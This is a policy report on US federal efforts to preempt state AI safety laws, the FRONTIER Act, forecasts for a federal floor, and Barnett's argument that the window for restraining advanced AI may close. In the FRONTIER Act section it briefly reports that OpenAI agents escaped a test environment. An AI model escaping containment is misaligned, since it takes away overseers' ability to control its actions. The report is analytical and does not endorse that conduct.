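Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, and its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal officials several tasks:

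- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose their share of the money left over in a federal broadband programme once they had paid for their networks.
- Other agencies had to consider limiting some grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce it while they received the money.
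- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what models may say.

A state that promised not to enforce its law would still have the statute but would get no protection from it. This would be a case of erosion, as the term is used for the fates of a rule, and it would happen without a vote in any legislature.

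Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC campaigns against preemption, but the order's terms largely support his point. Trump told his advisers to draft legislation for Congress, and the order limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows. He also told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, which suggests that the White House had learned from Blackburn's revolt. That exception covered only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

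A year later, the order had produced little that a court or a state had to obey. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Justice Department and xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled. The suits came too late to have started the rewrite, though they may have made Colorado's legislators more willing to settle.

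The FTC was due to publish its statement by March 2026. In July it voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft, which argued that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had repealed the anti-discrimination duty that Trump's order had singled out for criticism. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

The funding threat is harder to assess, because its main effect would be bills that legislators never introduced. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House also put direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Any deterrent effect was probably strongest there, since Republican legislators had the most to lose from a quarrel with Trump. The threat did not stop legislation in Democratic states. New York finished its RAISE Act, and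 Illinois passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. Of the three state frontier laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits (DLA Piper, 2026).

Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in the spring of 2026. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had helped to block similar bills in 2024 and 2025 because he feared they would hurt business. CCIA opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March and asked Lamont to veto it on 7 May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill despite this opposition and the threat of losing federal money. Legislators may have softened it enough to satisfy him, so he may still have been worried about investment.

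### A federal substitute

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework was a list of recommendations, so Congress still had to write a bill that could pass.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trahan accepted broad preemption of state laws, and Obernolte accepted federal duties on developers. They published their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June.

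| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties on developers | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Similar duties, plus federal power to suspend a dangerous model |

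The June draft would have raised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it offer higher salaries, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would also have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so enforcement would not have depended on the president alone.

Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt others. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text made no such distinction. The draft would have put little in place of some state laws. California makes developers of all sizes publish summaries of their training data, but the federal transparency rules would have covered only frontier developers. Voluntary standards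 would have replaced California's watermarking requirement. For companies that lost a state duty without gaining a federal one, the draft would have worked much like a three-year moratorium.

Bullock, a specialist in AI law, thought that courts would also apply the preemption clause more widely than its sponsors seemed to expect. He cited a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and California argued that it was regulating only sales. The Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might count as regulation of development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

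He was more worried about laws that states had not yet written, since risks will grow as models improve and states might want to respond in 2027 or 2028. Still, he thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had introduced, and he would have supported a similar bill with narrower preemption.

### From a three-year freeze to a floor

Opponents began their campaign before the June draft appeared. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, former congressman Brad Carson, complained that the draft turned the floor that states had built into a "federal ceiling". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "disastrous". Trahan also lacked her own party's support.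 Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the plan within a week, and the House Democrats' AI commission complained that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. According to Trahan's office, they limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill regulates, which answered the main objection of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and won its support. Critics had therefore persuaded the sponsors to narrow preemption before AI became a major election issue. Trahan also linked the bill to OpenAI's agents, which had "just this week" escaped from a test environment. The incident helped her promote the bill, but she is very unlikely to have rewritten it in the few days since the news broke.

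The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue must also undergo yearly audits if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The audit requirement would cover a well-funded start-up with $60 million in revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its main duties. The largest developers must also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

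The bill is stricter than SB 53 in other ways too. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million a day, rather than $1 million for each violation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers duties that states had already imposed, but the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their laws on children, on their own purchases of AI, and on businesses that use it.

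ARI welcomed the changes but still objected to the timing. Preemption would begin at once, while the market for licensed safety assessors would take years to develop, so developers could have a period with neither state audits nor working federal ones. The sponsors had also dropped the three-year limit, so states would lose authority permanently, though over fewer subjects than under the June draft.

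LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan group in urging House leaders to act immediately, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would use floor preemption, which leaves more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The timing suggests that the election changed her position, since she no longer needed to offer as much to a Republican majority.

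Under a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective, which can be difficult. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it hurts someone, whereas Trahan's July summary doesn't mention injury. If the federal law covered harmless escapes but gave developers ten days to report them, while a state law covered only injuries but gave developers three days, each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could let states keep any individual provision that is stricter, but if it required a comparison of whole laws, companies would have many opportunities to sue.

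### Is there really a patchwork?

In his order, Trump warned that "50 different regulatory regimes" would burden start-ups in particular. The argument is sound when states make incompatible demands, for example if a lender needs different notices and records in Colorado and Connecticut.

Frontier safety laws are a poor example of the problem. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Where one law is stricter, as with New York's shorter deadline, a company that obeys it usually satisfies the others too. Start-ups seldom train models large enough for these laws to apply.

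The sponsors therefore proposed to unify the rules that varied least. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would have left states free to regulate businesses that use AI, where conflicting rules cause the most trouble. Leaving those state laws in place makes political sense because they have many more defenders, but it means neither bill would have ended most of the fragmentation companies complained about.

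State legislators also answer that they have acted while Congress has not. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes their fear that preemption would stop them from dealing with new harms. Their record partly supports them, since the June draft copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, without which Congress would have had no working model.

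The weaknesses of state laws are a better argument for federal law than the differences between them. Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He also reports that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework, which the state has no realistic way to improve. A federal agency with money and technical staff could set minimum standards. That would require a new federal law, but Congress could pass one without overriding any stricter state law.

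In June 2026, officials used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. This gave companies another reason to want a federal statute, because a law with hearings and time limits would give developers more protection from such decisions than they have now.

### Why Congress did not act

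The FRONTIER Act's failure needs no special explanation, because most bills fail and this one had only a few months before the election. The two failures in 2025 are more surprising. Both times, Republicans controlled Congress and could attach preemption to a bill they badly wanted to pass, and in November Trump openly backed preemption.

Public attention explains little of the outcome, because AI was not yet a priority for most voters. Child safety explains more, since Blackburn's change of mind over it ended the compromise. The Republican governors probably mattered because opponents needed Republican votes, and a senator could side with a governor of the same party without appearing to join the Democrats. These explanations all involve federalism, since conservatives who usually favour less regulation also favour states' rights, and many Republican states had passed their own AI laws.

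These objections were much stronger because no federal law would have replaced the state laws. A senator who voted for the moratorium would have had to tell parents that Congress was removing their state's protections and offering nothing instead. The child-safety exception in Trump's order reduced that problem but gave other people nothing in return for the laws they would lose.

An ordinary bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans had to win over at least seven Democrats. Adding duties on companies to a federal substitute for state laws attracts Democrats but puts off others. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. If sponsors narrow preemption and add duties until Democrats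 accept the bill, the industry may prefer the state laws it already has.

This seems to explain the whole sequence best, because it accounts for both the attempts to override state laws without a substitute and the stalled bills that included one.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and H.R. 9925 will lapse with it unless both houses pass it first. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Democrats could pass a federal floor in the House without Obernolte's help. They would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove the state laws a floor would protect.

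## Predicting whether a safety rule will last

Six questions help predict whether AI firms will get a safety rule weakened, delayed or repealed. Each is about either a source of the firms' power or a condition that protected earlier regulations, and readers can answer most of them from public records.

| Question | What to look up | Likely fate if the answer favours the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Can the firms credibly leave? | Their profit in the market compared with the cost of complying; whether the law follows sales or location | Delay, or reversal before the rule starts |
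| Can the regulator check their claims? | A legal right to test models; the number of technical staff | Capture |
| How visible is the next decision? | Whether it needs a recorded vote or only guidance, a technical standard or a budget line | Delay or erosion |
| Are the firms united? | Letters for and against the rule; money spent on each side | Erosion, if few voters are watching |
| Who has invested in the rule? | Money already spent on compliance; officials and auditors whose work depends on the rule | Reversal |
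| How many actors must agree to undo it? | The easiest legal route to a change, and who on that route still needs persuading | Reversal |

A rule should survive in substance if most of the answers favour it.

A rule is often easiest to change outside the official process. For example, the Dodd-Frank swaps amendment passed as part of a funding bill. An official who has already promised to change a rule is also no longer an obstacle to changing it.

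### Eight AI cases

In the table, + means the answer favours the rule, − means it favours the rule's opponents, and ~ means it is mixed. Each score is a judgement about the situation just before the decision that determined the rule's outcome or, for SB 53, at signing. The total is the number of + scores minus the number of − scores.

| Rule | Leave | Check | Visible | United | Invested | Undo | Total | What happened |
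|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | + | ~ | + | + | − | − | +1 | Vetoed (fits badly) |
| SB 53 | + | − | − | + | ~ | + | +1 | In force so far |
| RAISE Act, first version | + | − | − | ~ | − | − | −3 | Weakened |
| Colorado's 2024 act | ~ | ~ | − | − | − | − | −4 | Delayed, then repealed |
| EU high-risk duties | ~ | − | − | − | − | + | −3 | Delayed |
| EU general-purpose duties | + | ~ | − | + | + | + | +3 | Kept on schedule |
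| Biden's reporting duty | + | ~ | + | ~ | − | − | 0 | Revoked (fits badly) |
| State AI laws facing the 2025 moratorium | + | ~ | − | + | + | − | +1 | Survived |

Colorado and California needed the same votes and signature to repeal their laws, but Colorado's governor and the act's sponsor had already promised to revise theirs. In the two cases that fit badly, a single person, Newsom or Trump, could end the rule, and this outweighed the other answers in a way that a simple total doesn't reflect.

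The sign of the total correctly predicts the outcome in six of the eight cases. We would do just as well using only the question about undoing a rule and predicting that only rules that are hard to undo will survive. The question about investment is right in all seven cases where it gives a clear answer, but it may mostly measure the rule's age, because nobody can invest much in a rule that a governor vetoes or a legislature repeals before it takes effect.

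Eight cases are far too few to settle which questions matter. Six questions with three answers each allow 729 combinations, and anyone who scores a case after learning the result will be tempted to make the score match it. Three of the totals are only +1, so changing a single answer from + to − would reverse the prediction. Giving every question equal weight is also a choice. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that no scoring scheme is neutral, because somebody has to decide what to measure and how to weigh it. Their own scheme scores how strongly a proposal emphasises goals such as safety or competition, not whether it would work.

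A fairer test would be to score rules before anyone knows whether they will last. Colorado's replacement law has perhaps an 85% to 90% chance of taking effect on 1 January 2027, because legislators would need a special session to stop it, though a court might intervene. The EU's high-risk duties have perhaps a 60% to 75% chance of starting in December 2027 without another delay. Companies still have little reason to prepare early, but officials will find it harder to blame missing standards a second time.

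### A federal floor in the next Congress

The new Congress runs for two years from 3 January 2027. This report forecasts that a federal law will place safety duties on frontier developers and leave stricter state laws in force, and that it will be signed or passed over a veto in that time.

The Democrats may hold as many as 261 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Hashim. They can therefore pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but Roll Call found them split in June between compromise and sweeping regulation. In the Senate, they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Some Republicans are interested. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

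Lawmakers who want to regulate AI may not support a federal floor that lets states set stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would have created a duty of care and let the government block dangerous models, but would also have overridden state laws. Two weeks later, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

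| Step | Chance, if the previous step succeeds | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes a bill with a floor | 80–90% | Democrats disagree about how far to go |
| The Senate finds 60 votes and keeps the floor | 35–55% | Republicans may demand that federal law override state laws |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 40–60% | He has spent a year attacking state AI laws |

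The low figures multiply to 11% and the high ones to 30%. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, so the last step depends almost entirely on Trump. Democrats could try to abolish the 60-vote requirement, but Trump would find it easier to veto a bill that no Republican had supported.

Hashim is more optimistic. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he predicted that a bill regulating frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. But a law without a floor would also fulfil his prediction. Trump could more easily accept a law that overrides stricter state rules, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the FRONTIER Act as a "uniform national standard". Such a law might have another 10% to 20% chance, which would put the chance of any federal frontier law at roughly 20% to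 50%. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* also reports that the journalist Casey Newton is cautious because Congress argued about social media for years after 2016 and never passed meaningful regulation.

The firms' position also offers less support than it seems to for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can add to. In June, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). This suggests that at least one leading developer can accept the duties in those laws. But a company that wants a single national rule gains little from a federal law that still lets every state add its own requirements.

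Several events would change the forecast:

- If Trump endorsed a floor, the chance of his signing might rise to 90% and the Senate's figure to 50–70%, for a total of 36% to 57%.
- A serious AI incident, especially one that injured people, would make it harder for Republican senators to vote no.
- A broader bill would probably lose Republican votes. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A letter from the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.
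- If no Senate committee had approved a bill by the end of 2027, the chance would fall below 10%, because the presidential campaign would leave little time for a compromise.

Democrats may also decide that a vetoed bill is useful in a campaign. Hickenlooper's letter calls the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the rules voters backed.

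If the law passed, outright repeal would be unlikely for several years. Opponents would need 60 votes in the Senate, and repeal would save developers little while similar laws in California, New York and Illinois still applied. The rates that Patashnik cited for American programmes imply a 12% to 14% chance of change or abolition within three years. But those rates exclude missed deadlines and weak enforcement, which did much of the damage to Dodd-Frank. A reasonable estimate is a 55% to 75% chance that an agency would be enforcing the law's main duties three years after it passed.

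### Power that leaves no record

A legislator may never propose an outside audit even though no company has asked her not to. She may fear losing investment, or she may think audits are a waste of money. Either reason would explain her silence, so we can't tell from it which is right.

The same problem affects bills that legislators do propose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Companies may have blocked the strict bills, but legislators may also have thought existing practice was a sensible place to start.

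Researchers could learn more when governments' dependence on AI investment changes for reasons unrelated to a particular rule. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith, and Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that local moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre expansion. If legislators in states that are counting on data centres now soften their safety bills before any company contacts them, and legislators elsewhere do not, that would be fairly good evidence of anticipated power. The test may not work this time, because analysts quoted in Revell's *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) expect AI spending to stay strong in 2027.

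Even when a company speaks to an official, it may be using influence rather than power. Say an official rates a strict rule at 10 and a mild one at 7. A company offers to build a data centre if she chooses the mild rule and threatens to close an office if she chooses the strict one. In Dowding's terms, which Bell and Hindmoor adopt, this combination of threat and offer is a "throffer". If the threat takes 2 from the strict rule's score and the offer adds 2 to the mild one's, she prefers the mild rule by 9 to 8, though she still thinks the strict one is better policy. If the company instead uses influence and convinces her that the strict rule would not work, she might rate it at 6 and choose the mild one because she now thinks it is better policy.

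The six questions would give the same forecast in both cases. They can help predict whether a rule will weaken, but not whether the public will be worse off as a result.

Dowding's definition does not solve the problem of silence either. Under it, a company has only influence if it "does not or could not threaten any sanctions". Read literally, this includes a company that never mentions its data centre to an official, even if the official is thinking mostly about that data centre. The definition therefore blurs the line between influence and power in cases where the theory of automatic power needs it to be clear.

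Public attention complicates prediction in a different way, because rules and attention affect each other. An incident can lead to a reporting law, which reveals more incidents and keeps voters interested. A law can also reassure voters that the problem has been dealt with, so they pay less attention. Politicians also have some control over how much the public sees. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise Schumer for holding much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. A forecast made when a rule passes may therefore be out of date a year later.

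### The "Closing Window" argument

The answers to all six questions could become less favourable as AI develops. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they later agree that they should.

The restraint that Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind would demand a lot of governments. They would have to ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rival countries verify all of this.

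The paper lists 15 ways to lose that option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Number of pathways | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods; the release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips that governments cannot track; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' influence; countries' refusal to accept inspections |

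Most of the argument depends on the technical pathways. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. If someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments therefore have to monitor far more computers, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If this continues, training a dangerous model might eventually take so little computing power that no monitoring system could detect it.

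According to Barnett, companies' growing power makes these problems worse. The people who lead AI companies tend to believe strongly in advanced AI and expect to gain from it, so they will lobby against restraint. They may also use their own AI systems to persuade the public. This could increase society's dependence on AI and make governments less willing to accept inspections.

Recent American politics offers some evidence that the companies' power is not steadily growing. The industry failed to override state laws in 2025, its candidates did badly in 2026, and the main federal bill was narrowed to take less authority from the states. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. This evidence is consistent with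 Barnett's rating of company influence as "reversible".

But these defeats do not affect the technical part of the argument, because chips spread and training becomes cheaper whoever wins an election. The stronger reply is that much of the window is still open, as Barnett acknowledges. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips.

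Barnett also says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which makes the argument hard to test. If that point had not arrived by 2030, a supporter could say that it was close. Carvão and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they understand them, changing course is expensive. This is a good reason to take cheap precautions now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, but a weaker reason for expensive restrictions, which need separate evidence that the danger is near.

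The argument also has limited relevance to most of the rules scored above. Barnett notes that monitoring every training run may not matter much to a system based on liability or on companies' own safety frameworks. A law like SB 53 could last for decades and still leave governments unable to stop the training of a dangerous model.

### Designing a rule to last

Legislators can improve the answers to all six questions when they write a rule, but each improvement costs something.

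A law that applies wherever a company sells its models gives the company no reason to move its headquarters. However, some companies will withhold products from a small market, and officials may struggle to enforce penalties against a developer based abroad.

To check companies' claims, evaluators need a legal right to test models before release, including models that developers use only internally. Barnett also suggests staff interviews and resident inspectors like those in American nuclear power stations. But access creates security risks, because every additional copy of a model or connection to it is another target for thieves. The British institute's hacking tests also showed that evaluations can harm outsiders. Governments would have to pay for secure facilities as well as staff.

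Independent funding protects evaluators from quiet budget cuts. A levy on developers could easily raise the $100 million a year that the June draft proposed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is about 0.02% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026. But legislators would lose some control over the agency, which might become reluctant to upset the companies that pay for it. Setting the levy in law, rather than negotiating it with the industry every few years as the FDA does, would reduce that danger but not remove it, since Congress could still cut the money, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

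Legislators could keep a law's coverage from shrinking as training becomes more efficient by having its compute threshold fall automatically each year unless an agency publicly decided otherwise. Opponents would then have to win a visible decision rather than rely on nobody acting. The rate is hard to choose. Across Barnett's range, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to somewhere between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^24 after a year to cover the same level of ability. If the threshold fell too fast, the law would burden small developers of harmless models, and if it fell too slowly, the law would miss dangerous ones.

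When several bodies enforce a rule, such as federal agencies and state attorneys general, no single official can abandon it. But companies then face conflicting interpretations and sometimes several lawsuits over one incident. Shared definitions would limit the conflict, though writing them would become the next decision made with little public attention.

Legislators can also start a few simple duties early, so that companies, auditors and officials have invested in the rule before the next election. The EU's duties on general-purpose models benefited from an early start. The drawback is that companies may have to comply before good standards exist. When a federal law replaces state ones, Congress could keep the state duties in force until the federal system is working. This would avoid the gap in oversight that ARI saw in the FRONTIER Act, but it would create some duplicate paperwork.

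Designing a rule that keeps the firms divided is harder. Legislators could reward developers that accept stricter testing, for example with preference in government contracts, which would give those firms a reason to defend the rule. But such rewards would also favour companies that can afford the tests, which risks the kind of capture Stigler described.

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that both parties have to write a law for it to be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". Bipartisan support clearly helps, but most of Dodd-Frank lasted without it. Winning that support can also require concessions, such as the June draft's three-year ban on new state rules.

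Making a rule hard to undo protects it whether or not it works. A badly chosen safety test could last as long as the Civil Aeronautics Board's barriers to new airlines. Legislators can reduce this risk by making the basic duties hard to repeal but letting the regulator replace individual tests, as long as it publishes its reasons and outside evaluators can challenge them. Companies would still have some room to weaken the rule through its details, so the regulator would need enough expertise to tell a better test from an easier one.
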